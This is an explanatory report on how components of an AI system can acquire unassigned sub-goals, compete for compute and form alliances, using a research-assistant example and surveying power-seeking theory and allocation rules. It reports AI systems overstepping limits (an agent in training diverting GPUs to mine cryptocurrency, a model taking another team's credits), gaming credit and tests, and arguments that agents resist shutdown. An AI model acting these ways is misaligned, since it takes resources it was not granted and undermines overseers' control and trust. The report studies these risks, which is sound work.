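# Emergent sub-goals and alliances among competing components of an AI system

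## What are the components, and what do they compete for?

Engineers often build an AI system from several parts. For example, one part looks up information, another writes, a third checks the result, and some mechanism decides which output to use. Each part follows its own instruction or raises its own score, but they all share processors, budget and time, so they can interfere with each other. At least in principle, they can also come to pursue goals nobody gave them, cooperate at another part's expense, and divert the whole system from its purpose even though each part still follows its instruction.

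Before these systems existed, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, explained a mind as a society of many small processes, each mindless by itself. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* traces the idea to Minsky's work with his colleague Seymour Papert on a block-building robot, for which they found that no single method was enough. In Minsky's example of a child at play, a process called Wrecker needs a tower to smash, so it activates another process, Builder. The two later conflict over whether the tower is high enough.

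### A research assistant with 100 units an hour

For example, a research assistant might have 100 units of compute an hour to answer users' questions. It has three parts. The designers tell Search to find relevant sources, Check to remove false claims, and Write to deliver quickly. They want the assistant as a whole to deliver correct answers promptly.

In this report, a component is a part of an AI system that chooses actions by its own directive, meaning the objective or instruction its designers gave it. Search qualifies because it decides which query to send next and when to stop, while a spelling corrector that always makes the same substitutions does not. The distinction is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions of an AI agent and found autonomy in all of them. They use the term to mean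 the capacity to act without step-by-step guidance, and they grade it on a scale.

The design intent is what the designers wanted the whole system to achieve, whether or not the directives capture it. The research assistant's directives capture it badly. Only Check's directive concerns correctness, only Write's concerns promptness, and none of the three specifies how long a user should wait to have one more error removed. The designers presumably had a view on that, but they left it out of the directives, so the wait will depend on how much compute each component happens to get.

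### Where components come from

Some components are modules that designers build into a single learning system. In an actor-critic algorithm, a standard method of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a short-sighted actor and a passive critic can together produce long-term planning. The critic is a borderline component because it acts only through its estimates. Other modules have opposed objectives. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency* that training can fail when one network gets too strong, because the training signal disappears. Modules are the easiest components to study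 because their designers drew the boundaries between them and wrote down their objectives.

Teams of language-model agents are newer and more loosely organised. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools in a loop, deciding after each result what to do next. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Google that proposes scientific hypotheses. One agent generates the hypotheses, others criticise, rank and rework them, and a Supervisor agent manages the task queue and allocates computing resources. Every agent ran on the same family of models, Gemini 2.0, so much of the difference between them comes from their prompts, the written instructions they work from.

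The system in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) comes closer to Search, Check and Write. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel, and a separate CitationAgent then matches the report's claims to sources. Anthropic's engineers found that short instructions led to ordinary mistakes. In one case, three subagents followed an instruction that said little more than to research the semiconductor shortage, but one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while the other two duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

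Researchers disagree about how much independence such agents have. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) reports a worry among researchers in the older field of multi-agent systems that many language-model teams lack genuine autonomy and sophisticated social interaction. The system that Anthropic described supports this worry, since its lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another in the meantime. Components that cannot communicate can hardly make a deal, even when both would gain from it, so they could be called allies only figuratively.

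Training can also produce an optimising process that no designer asked for. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser as a system that searches possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimiser. The trained network may be one too, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. They cited experiments in which networks had learned optimisation algorithms, but wrote that the conditions under which training produces a mesa-optimizer were very poorly understood.

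*Risks from Learned Optimization* cautions that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimisation process, not a "subagent" that has emerged inside it. A learned optimiser therefore best fits the definition of a component when the network is itself one part of a larger system, as when Search is a trained network that has come to rank sources by a criterion of its own. The paper gives no support to the much bolder hypothesis that several optimisers bargain within one network. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the general problem of keeping an agent's parts, designed or not, from working at cross purposes.

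### What runs short

The most obvious things components compete for are processor time and memory. When several agents share one computer, their commands may together need more memory than it has, and some of them fail. *ToolSched* (2026) staggers the commands to address this, based on the machine's current capacity, without changing what the agents finally do. Such a scheduler is an allocation rule, the procedure that decides how much of a shared resource each component gets or whose action the system carries out.

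Agents that call a model over the network face other limits. Providers cap the number of requests and tokens (words or fragments of words) that a customer may use per minute. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 agents that shared one access key to Anthropic's models. Contention made agents fail before finishing, and those agents had used about 135,000 tokens. According to *HiveMind*, the common software for assembling such teams links agents together but doesn't manage resources, because it treats access to the model as unlimited. Access is then allocated roughly first come, first served, by default rather than by anyone's choice.

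Tokens are worth competing for because using more of them improves results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A component whose score rises with the number of tokens it uses will always have a use for more, unless its directive or the allocation rule sets a stopping point.

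Models put in charge of a budget divide it poorly. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) gave six leading models sets of six problems to solve under one shared budget. The models consistently fell short of what they could do on each problem separately, and neither a larger budget nor access to tools reliably closed the gap. Anthropic's early lead agents started as many as 50 subagents for a simple query. Its engineers then wrote an allocation rule into the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

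Agents can also compete for context space. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The lead agent in Anthropic's system, for example, saves its plan to a separate memory because text beyond 200,000 tokens gets cut off. Each agent normally has its own window, so competition starts when several agents report to the same reader. If Search fills Write's window with sources, there may be no room left for Check's objections.

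Unlike all of these, control of the next action cannot be divided. The assistant can split its 100 units 60 to 40, but at any moment it either sends the answer or holds it back, and Write and Check may favour different choices.

Finally, the components compete for credit for success. The user gives one rating to one answer, and a training procedure or a supervising agent has to decide which component earned it. That decision matters little if the components have stopped learning and their shares are fixed. But if the credit a component receives in one hour determines its compute in the next, Search gets more compute if it appears responsible for a good answer, even when Check did the work.

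### Three meanings of "goal"

Suppose Write begins sending drafts to users before Check has finished with them. Whether Write now has the goal of avoiding Check depends on what "goal" means, and people who study these systems use the word in at least three ways.

In one sense, Write's goal is its directive to deliver quickly. Anyone can read the prompt and see that this directive does not include avoiding Check.

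"Goal" can also mean what the component has learned to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to get through mazes in which every door is red. The designers' objective, which they call the base objective, gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, while a rival objective gives 1 for reaching anything red. The two objectives give identical scores on every training maze, so good performance in training doesn't reveal which one the agent has learned. Testing it in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors may reveal which. Similarly, Write could have learned to minimise either the time until a draft goes out or the number of steps before it does. These goals look alike until someone makes Check very fast. Researchers have to examine a component's inner workings or change its circumstances to find out what it has learned.

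In the loosest sense, a goal is something an observer ascribes to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. This sense comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) describes a strategy of attributing beliefs and desires to a system and predicting that it will do what is rational for an agent that has them. Any system whose behaviour can be predicted this way counts as intentional, "whatever its innards". In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett has the observer first decide to treat the object as a rational agent, then work out what beliefs it ought to have given its place and purpose, then what desires, and finally predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Hammond and colleagues adopt this view for AI systems and ascribe goals only where that is useful, by which they mean predictive.

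The main objection to ascribing goals is that it is too easy. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap can be described as optimising an objective, namely behaving like a bottle cap. That description is true but predicts nothing new. We should therefore ascribe to Write a goal of avoiding Check only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. If Write skips Check only when checking would delay the answer, its directive to "deliver quickly" already predicts everything it does. If Write still skips Check when Check is idle and could clear a draft at once, the extra goal predicts something that the directive does not.

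Researchers can observe mostly behaviour, including messages, in a running team of agents. Behaviour can justify ascribing a goal to an agent far more easily than it can justify a claim about what a network has learned. The same is true of sub-goals, which are goals that a component pursues because they help with another goal. A sub-goal is emergent if no designer specified it and it arose from planning, learning, selection or the interaction of components.

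### From scarcity to drift

The research assistant could go astray in four steps. The first is scarcity. The three components together could use more than 100 units, so any compute Check uses is unavailable to Search and Write. The second is a new sub-goal. Search finds better sources when it has more compute, and it begins running long queries early in the hour, before the others have claimed theirs. Its directive mentions finding sources but not holding on to compute.

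Then Search and Write form an alliance. In an alliance, which game theorists call a "coalition", two or more components coordinate their actions for a joint gain. Search sends its passages to Write in a form that Check skips, and Search and Write split the units that Check would have used. Alliances are not inherently harmful. Search and Check could coordinate to discard an unreliable website at the outset, which would save compute and spare the user some errors. An alliance is collusion if it works against the system's rules or against the joint objective, which is the measure of success set for the system as a whole.

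The last step is goal drift, a lasting shift by a component or a whole system away from the goal it was given. The assistant now consistently returns quick answers with plenty of sources but more mistakes, even though Search still finds relevant sources, Write still delivers quickly, and Check still removes the false claims that reach it.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. Agents that run out of tokens may simply crash, and a component that hoards compute may do so alone. Drift does not require an alliance, because an allocation rule that gives Check too few resources would make the answers worse by itself. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues still considered goals that belong to a group of agents, rather than to any member, somewhat speculative. No known experiment follows scarcity, a new sub-goal, an alliance and drift through one system, so the evidence for each comes from separate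 work on game theory, older learning systems, and teams of language-model agents.

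## How can a component acquire a goal that nobody gave it?

Search's directive mentions only relevant sources, yet in the example it began running long queries early in the hour and so held on to compute. This behavior could have arisen in several ways. Search might have predicted that more compute would bring better sources. Training might have reinforced whatever Search was doing when answers turned out well. Engineers might have kept copying the version of Search with the best scores, which happened to be the version that used the most compute. Or Search might have treated searching as an end in itself and continued long after it stopped helping the answer. Only the first route requires foresight, meaning that a component chooses an action because of what the action will lead to.

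### Planning

Suppose Search finds a good source 60% of the time with 30 units of compute and 80% of the time with 50. If Search can predict this, its directive gives it a reason to get the extra 20 units, for instance by starting early, and getting compute becomes a sub-goal. Check and Write could arrive at the same sub-goal from different directives, since removing errors and writing quickly also take compute.

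The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would try to acquire resources and would resist being turned off. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea the form that later writers quote, called the instrumental convergence thesis. His thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

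Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the instrumental convergence thesis combines two claims, that a resource would help with many goals and that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is a much larger claim than that a component will take 20 units from Check. He also accepts that most people pursue money to some degree. Still, even at this smaller scale, a component may not pursue a resource that would be useful to it. Search may have learned to stay within its share even when more compute would help.

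*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of the argument for a simplified kind of agent. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a certain reward, and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. In the main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The room on the right offers slightly more choice, because the agent can settle in either of two positions there but in only one on the left.

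Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how much reward the agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward from state $s$ onwards under the best policy, $R(s)$ is the reward for the agent's current state, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions. If the reward for every state is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that one state's reward. A position from which the agent can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers. With $n$ states within easy reach, the power is $n/(n+1)$, so each further option adds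 less than the one before.

The theorem applies to any reward function and doesn't assume that rewards are random. It considers every way of rearranging the function's rewards among the states. Suppose two actions lead into separate regions, and one region offers a copy of every option in the other, plus some more. The action that leads to more options is then optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the other. In this sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

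An agent with 50 units of compute can do everything it could do with 30, and more, so compute seems to be a clear case of a resource that gives an agent options. But Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Their proofs therefore don't cover competition between components.

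The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which trained networks rarely have, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this requirement and considers decision-makers that range from optimal to random, including some that learn from their environment. Its argument depends on whether changing some parameter, such as the objective, can redirect the decision-maker's choices.

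Most rearrangements of an agent's rewards may favour taking compute, but a trained agent has only one set of goals, and its designers did not pick that set at random. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Shutting down is best for this agent, whatever the rearranged versions of it would do. He also shows that the count depends on how we define the states. If we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where all it can do is count sheep, the network offers the most options. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there, yet a sophisticated agent would presumably see little difference between this network and being shut down.

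In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but one component of a research assistant has little chance of that.

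### A component that already has enough

Suppose the designers change Search's directive to "find five relevant sources", for which 30 units are enough. If Search always gets its 30 units, more compute doesn't help, so it has no reason to take more. But if a surge of work for Check leaves Search short in five hours out of a hundred, a reserve of ten units could raise its chance of success from 95% to nearly 100%. Search will build up the reserve if it picks the plan most likely to succeed, but not if it accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance. A modest directive thus limits how much compute a planning component has reason to take, but removes that reason entirely only if the quota is dependable or the component accepts less than the highest chance of success.

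Language-model agents respond to how useful a resource is, but most seldom break rules to get it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks that an office might give a remote assistant, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to keep cloud services running on too small a budget and could take credits from another team. In another, it had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use an account with more privileges than its own. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

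When the rules forbade the shortcut and the approved procedure worked, the models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs, compared with 37 of 210 when the approved procedure could not succeed. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In two conditions that both allowed the shortcut, the models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the task, which left almost no cases. This comparison is the closest to the situation of a component that has enough compute.

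Models also responded differently to the same situation. When the approved route was blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and explained that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

These findings fit the planning argument but don't show that the models planned. The models could have learned a habit of using whatever tool gets a task done, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results do not by themselves confirm instrumental convergence. Each agent also worked alone, so the other team had no agent to take the credits back.

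### Reinforcement

A component can also learn to hold compute without predicting anything. Training strengthens behaviour that precedes success, so the training procedure must determine which of many earlier actions contributed to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

The computer scientist John Holland proposed a solution in the 1980s for systems made of many if-then rules, each with a strength. When several rules fit the situation, each bids a fraction of its strength for the right to act, and the winner transfers that amount to the rule that acted before it. A reward from outside goes to the rule in control when it arrives. Holland called this procedure the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water towards a fire.

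For example, let each rule bid a tenth of its strength and let each success pay 50. The last rule in a chain gains strength as long as it bids less than 50, so it levels off at a strength of 500. By then it pays 50 to the rule before it, which also levels off at 500, and so on back to the start. Rules that prepare a success therefore gain strength from it, even if the reward comes much later. But this simple version of the bucket brigade pays a rule that does nothing useful just as much if it holds control somewhere along the chain, and the added strength lets that rule bid more for control the next time.

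The research assistant would have the same problem if training credited a good rating to whichever component acted last, usually Write. Training would then strengthen any habit that keeps Write last, such as sending the draft before Check can reopen it. Staying in control would become a sub-goal of Write's, even if nothing in Write represents a reason for it. A component that hoards because it plans ahead should stop soon after it learns that its quota is secure, whereas a reinforced habit should persist until further training weakens it.

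Credit went to the wrong component more directly in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb, or heuristics, to discover new concepts and new heuristics. Each heuristic had a score that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. By Lenat's account, one new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score, but it only added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable discovery appeared. Heuristics could also modify Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally prevented them from modifying a small part of the program.

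Eurisko had produced this heuristic while varying its own rules, and the scoring system then raised the heuristic's worth. The heuristic contained no plan to gain worth, so it had the goal of getting credit only in Dennett's loose sense.

### The agent that diverted GPUs

A recent case occurred during the training of ROME, a language model agent for programming and other computer tasks. *Let It Flow*, a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team trained it. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, ROME has 30 billion parameters, and the team first published the report in December 2025 and revised it in January.

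*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and used some of the GPUs reserved for its training to mine cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either, and the agent's tasks did not require them. The research team began investigating after a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from its training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a faulty setting, but the violations recurred in several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

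*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The phrase is odd because an instrumental action helps with some goal, and mining did not help with the tasks. The planning argument therefore explains the case only if the agent had another goal that money or compute would advance, and the team's account mentions none. Press reports made the behaviour sound more deliberate. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described a "side hustle" and observed that cryptocurrency offers AI agents a way into the economy.

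Credit assignment offers a more ordinary explanation. The reward stage of ROME's training gave each whole episode one score, then adjusted the agent according to these scores. If the agent solved its task in an episode where it also started mining, the mining could have received some of the credit. The agent could also have tried mining because it had been trained on a great deal of mining code. Neither explanation has been tested, and in its account of the incident the team does not report whether episodes with mining earned higher scores. The case is good evidence that an agent can divert shared compute to a purpose nobody gave it, but weak evidence about why it does so.

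### Selection

Selection replaces components with copies of the ones that did best, whereas reinforcement changes a component that stays in place. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray demonstrated selection with Tierra, a simulated computer inhabited by small programs that copied themselves. Ray wrote only the first program, which was 80 instructions long. The system gave every program slices of processor time, introduced random errors into the copies, and removed mostly the oldest programs when memory filled up. It didn't score the programs, and those that left more copies became more common.

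Programs only 45 instructions long, which Ray called parasites, soon appeared. They lacked the code for copying, so they ran a neighbour's copying code instead, and they multiplied quickly because they were short. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, that code redirected the parasite's processor time to copying the hyper-parasite. Once the parasites had died out, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could copy themselves only with the help of similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that exploited this cooperation. Ray had designed none of these strategies, and no program in Tierra could predict anything, yet the programs competed for processor time and some came to depend on one another.

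Engineers also select components when they compare versions of a prompt or a model and keep the ones that score best. Suppose 1 in 100 copies of Search starts its queries early, and this raises its score enough that an early starter leaves 1.2 copies in the next round for every copy that another version leaves. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of early starters to the rest is $1.2^n/99$, which passes 1 in the 26th round. Most copies of Search then start early, though the engineers may never have looked at start times. Early starting spreads this way only if a version's score reflects its own use of compute. If the engineers scored whole assistants instead, early starts that hurt Check would count against the version that made them.

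Selection can favour complex components as well as simple ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant wrote about subsystem alignment, uses evolution as an example. Organisms have drives that correlate with having offspring, but they also want many other things. Similarly, a search for a good pizza-maker might produce a system with a goal of kneading dough. Such a goal is easier to pursue than the original one, but like the maze agent's goal of reaching red things, it can stop matching the original in new situations. A selected component may also be able to plan, and it will then plan for the goal it acquired through selection.

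### Fitness-seeking

Training or selection could leave a component with the goal of doing well in training or selection. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* called a family of such motivations "fitness-seeking". One AI might seek reward in its current task, another reinforcement for each single action, and a third deployment by its developers. Redwood, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, argues that these goals are plausible because they are simple and would have served an AI well throughout its training. It also cites behavior seen in current models, such as writing a test's expected results directly into a program or playing down problems in their own work. This behavior is consistent with fitness-seeking, but also with a collection of separate bad habits, and Redwood describes its analysis as inherently speculative.

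A fitness-seeking component would combine the routes, with training supplying the goal of scoring well and planning finding new ways to achieve it. Eurisko's heuristic could only take credit by adding its name to lists of discoverers, but a fitness-seeking Search that works out how the supervising agent assigns credit could look for any way to appear responsible for a good answer, including ways that never occurred in training.

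Redwood considers such AIs safer in some respects than ones with ambitious long-term goals, because their developers can often satisfy them with few resources. In the research assistant, the designers might guarantee Search a high score as long as it appears to cooperate. But as with the uncertain quota, Redwood says a sufficiently capable AI may take control to make sure that it gets its reward, however little the reward takes to provide. A component with 30 units of compute and no access to the scoring would lack the capability and opportunity to do this.

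### Delegation

A component can also go wrong by taking its directive too literally. *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), a post by Demski and Garrabrant, describes an agent that builds houses and delegates the stairs to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it may put a magnificent staircase where the bedrooms should go. Its sub-goal should "point back" to the main goal, so that it cares about stairs only in the context of houses. This is difficult to achieve without giving the sub-agent the entire job of building houses. *Embedded Agency*, also by Demski and Garrabrant, gives a more drastic example. An agent that wants to save the world creates a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent proposes plans that would make more money but destroy the world.

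The designers gave the stair-builder the goal of building stairs, but never the goal of building them without limit. Search's directive also leaves out the limit. The designers wanted relevant sources only for as long as these improve the answer, but they just told Search to find them, so it may keep looking for a twentieth source when Write needs five. This takes no foresight, since a simple loop that searches until someone stops it would do the same. But a component with foresight can find more ways to serve its narrow goal and can see that more compute would help.

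Delegation also causes a problem when the larger system can judge a component only by its reports. The system may then reward Search for convincing the other components that its sources are good, whether or not they are.

A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, objected that ordinary engineering already handles such mismatches. At work, he worried about differences between what his machine-learning models optimised and what he wanted, but he could usually limit the damage because a model could affect the world only through its output. For example, one of his models chose which items to show to a user, and he argued that even a superhuman AI in its place could not do much harm.

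David Manheim replied that the problem doesn't depend on how clever the subsystem is. If the designers cannot pass on the full objective, the subsystem's goal is incomplete, and the known corrections for a flawed measure work only once the goal is well defined. That is a good reason to expect mismatches, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist's point that a narrow output limits the harm they can do. Rohin Shah, a co-author of Turner's, questioned whether sub-goals have to be open-ended at all. When he writes a post, he tries to make it good, but only for a limited time and with his usual methods. Designers could limit Search in the same way, with a deadline and a fixed list of permitted tools.

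Demski and Garrabrant concede much of this. They think the problem may be manageable for subsystems that people design completely, and they worry more about subsystems that emerge when a system searches for solutions by trial and error. In the comments, Garrabrant also said it was unrealistic to expect a component to gain too much power and then optimise exactly what its programmers had specified. He thought a system was much more likely to go off in some random direction.

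The strength of nostalgebraist's objection therefore depends on what a component can do. It is convincing for a model that only picks items from a list, but much less so for an agent like ROME, which could run code and reach a network. Even a Search that can only return passages affects Check and Write in a way its output doesn't show, because every extra query uses compute they could have used. How much they lose depends on the rules for sharing compute.

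## What does scarcity change?

As long as the three components together need less than 100 units, it hardly matters how the assistant divides its compute. When they could use more than that, the allocation rule determines what a component must do to get compute. Search gains by starting early if units go to whichever component requests them first, but not if each component has a fixed third. The fixed split, however, leaves Check's units idle whenever it has nothing to check. Components that plan, learn or go through selection tend to get better at whatever the rule rewards, so the same shortage can lead to different sub-goals under different rules.

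### Shares in proportion to claims

Suppose a supervising agent divides the compute according to how thoroughly each component justifies its request, and writing a justification takes compute. The supervisor keeps 10 units for itself and divides the other 90, an amount we can call $V$. If component $i$ spends $x_i$ on its claim and the others together spend $X_{-i}$, its share of $V$ equals its share of the total spending. After paying for its claim, it has this much left for its work:

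$$\pi_i = V\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+X_{-i}}-x_i$$

One more unit of spending raises the component's allocation by about $V X_{-i}/(x_i+X_{-i})^2$. The component gains by spending more if this is above 1, and by spending less if it is below 1. In equilibrium, where no component can gain by changing only its own spending, it is exactly 1 for all of them. If $n$ identical components each spend $x$, the others spend $(n-1)x$ and the total is $nx$, so

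$$V\,\frac{(n-1)x}{n^2x^2}=1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}$$

With three components, each uses 20 units to compete and receives 30, which leaves it 10 for its work. The contest uses up 60 of the 90 units, yet every component gets the same share as in an equal split. The waste grows with the number of competitors, and ten components would use up 81 of the 90 units.

All three would be better off if each spent 10 units, since each would still receive 30 and have 20 left. But one of them could then raise its spending to about 22 and have about 25 left, so keeping spending low would require an agreement that each has a reason to break.

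The derivation assumes that every extra unit is equally useful to a component. A Search component that needs only five sources would stop claiming earlier. The waste also depends on how components make their claims. If they pay for compute in an internal currency, another component can spend it later, but compute used to write justifications can't be recovered.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran this contest with language-model agents. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro competed for a resource worth 2, for which the formula gives bids of 0.5 each. When the researchers instructed each agent to maximise its payoff in the current round only, the bids settled at about that level. In a second prompt, they told the agents that there would be ten rounds and that if everyone bid less, the shares would stay the same and everyone's costs would fall.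 They also advised the agents to signal cooperation with a low bid. In one run, the bids soon fell to 0.1 and 0.2, and the lower bidder's payoff rose from 0.50 to about 0.57 even though it had the smaller share.

Yao and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to cooperate if they have the opportunity. But the second prompt gave the agents the strategy as well as the opportunity. When a prompt mentioned several rounds but left out the strategy, the agents changed their actions only slowly, and their final actions depended on their random first move.

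### The strongest bid wins

Only one component can control the next action, so a system may give control to the highest bidder. In Holland's bucket brigade, rules bid a fraction of the strength they have built up. In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) proposed that each module of a robot instead bid what it expects to lose if the robot obeys another module.

Each module first learns, from its own rewards, a value $Q_i(x,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $x$. This is the total reward it expects, with later rewards counting for less. It then proposes its favourite action, $a_i$, with a bid $W_i(x)$, and the robot carries out the action with the highest bid. Every module that lost adjusts its bid:

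$$W_i(x)\;\longrightarrow\; Q_i(x,a_i)-\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_b Q_i(y,b)\Big)$$

The arrow means that the bid moves part of the way towards the value on the right. The first term is the value the module predicted if the robot obeyed it. The bracket is what the module got instead, which is a reward $r_i$ plus the value of the new state $y$ discounted by $\gamma$. The winner does not update its bid. Its expected loss from being obeyed is zero, so if it did update, its bid would shrink until another module outbid it, and the competition would never end.

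For example, suppose sending a draft now is worth 1.1 to Write and 0 to Check, while waiting for one more check is worth 1.0 to Write and 0.9 to Check. If each bids the value of its favourite action, Write wins with 1.1 against 0.9, the assistant sends the draft, and the two together get 1.1. If each instead bids what it would lose if the other action were chosen, Check wins with 0.9 against 0.1, the assistant waits, and the two together get 1.9.

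*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) tested the idea on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers, avoid getting in the family's way and return to its base to recharge. A single agent learning the whole job scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with strict priorities scored 8.6. Eight modules using the basic form of W-learning scored 13.4. The best method, which scored 18.2, let the modules negotiate at every step. One module announced its action, the module that would lose most from that action took over, and this repeated until no other module would lose more than the current leader. The negotiation took 2.3 rounds on average.

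Bidding plain values scored 15.3, better than basic W-learning, although the example with Write and Check would suggest the opposite. Humphrys explains that the goals of the robot's modules were mostly to move towards or away from something. If a small diversion set one module back only a little, the other usually lost little by missing it.

He concluded that selfishness among the modules was justified, but a search had set the limits of that selfishness. A genetic algorithm, which selects and varies candidates over many generations, tried different reward sizes for the modules and kept the combinations that gave the whole robot the best scores. In the best combination for the negotiating method, one module's reward for identifying a person was 1.00, while another's reward for reaching the plug was only 0.01.

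Reward sizes matter because this rule favors the component with the most to lose. A module with rewards of 1 and 0 outbids an otherwise identical module with rewards of 0.1 and 0. A formula computed the robot modules' bids from experience, so they couldn't exaggerate. But a language-model agent that describes how badly a delay would hurt its work could overstate the harm, and the rule would give it a reason to.

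### The highest total wins

An arbiter can also add up what each action is worth to all the components and choose the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this rule. Each component reports a value for every possible action, not just its favourite, and the arbiter maximises

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The result may be a compromise that no component would have proposed. How good it is depends on how the components learn their values. Russell and Zimdars found that the system reaches the best overall policy if every component uses Sarsa, but not if they use the better-known Q-learning. Sarsa learns from the actions the system goes on to take, whereas Q-learning wrongly assumes that the component, rather than the arbiter, will choose every action from the next step onwards.

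The mistake can prevent a resource from ever being used. Suppose the assistant has a reserve of compute that it can use once. The reserve is worth 10 to whichever component gets it, Search or Check, and nothing to the other. The arbiter can also wait an hour, and each component discounts a reward that comes an hour later to 90% of its full value. With Q-learning, each component's estimate assumes that it will get the reserve after the wait, so both report 9 for waiting. Waiting then totals 18, compared with 10 for either use of the reserve, so the arbiter waits. An hour later the totals are the same, so it waits again, and neither component ever gets anything. With Sarsa, the components would learn that no reward follows the waiting, so their values for it would fall and the arbiter would use the reserve.

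Each component in this example reports what would be true if it were alone, and the arbiter adds up two outcomes that can't both happen. Neither component lies or tries to take control.

Adding values also requires the components to measure them on the same scale. Simpkins and Isbell (2019) tested this in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* with a simulated rabbit that had one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the arbiter that summed the modules' values settled at a clearly lower score, although the wolf module's preferences had not changed. Engineers who combine components from different teams could make this change by accident.

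### Can an arbiter be neutral?

In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued that no ideal arbiter is possible. They treated a system's components as voters and applied a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about combining individual preferences into a group choice. Simpkins and Isbell list five properties that an ideal arbiter should have:

- It can handle any set of components.
- If every component prefers an action, it chooses that action.
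- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one component's values by a constant doesn't change its choice.
- No component always gets its way.

If there are at least three actions to choose from, no arbiter can have all five.

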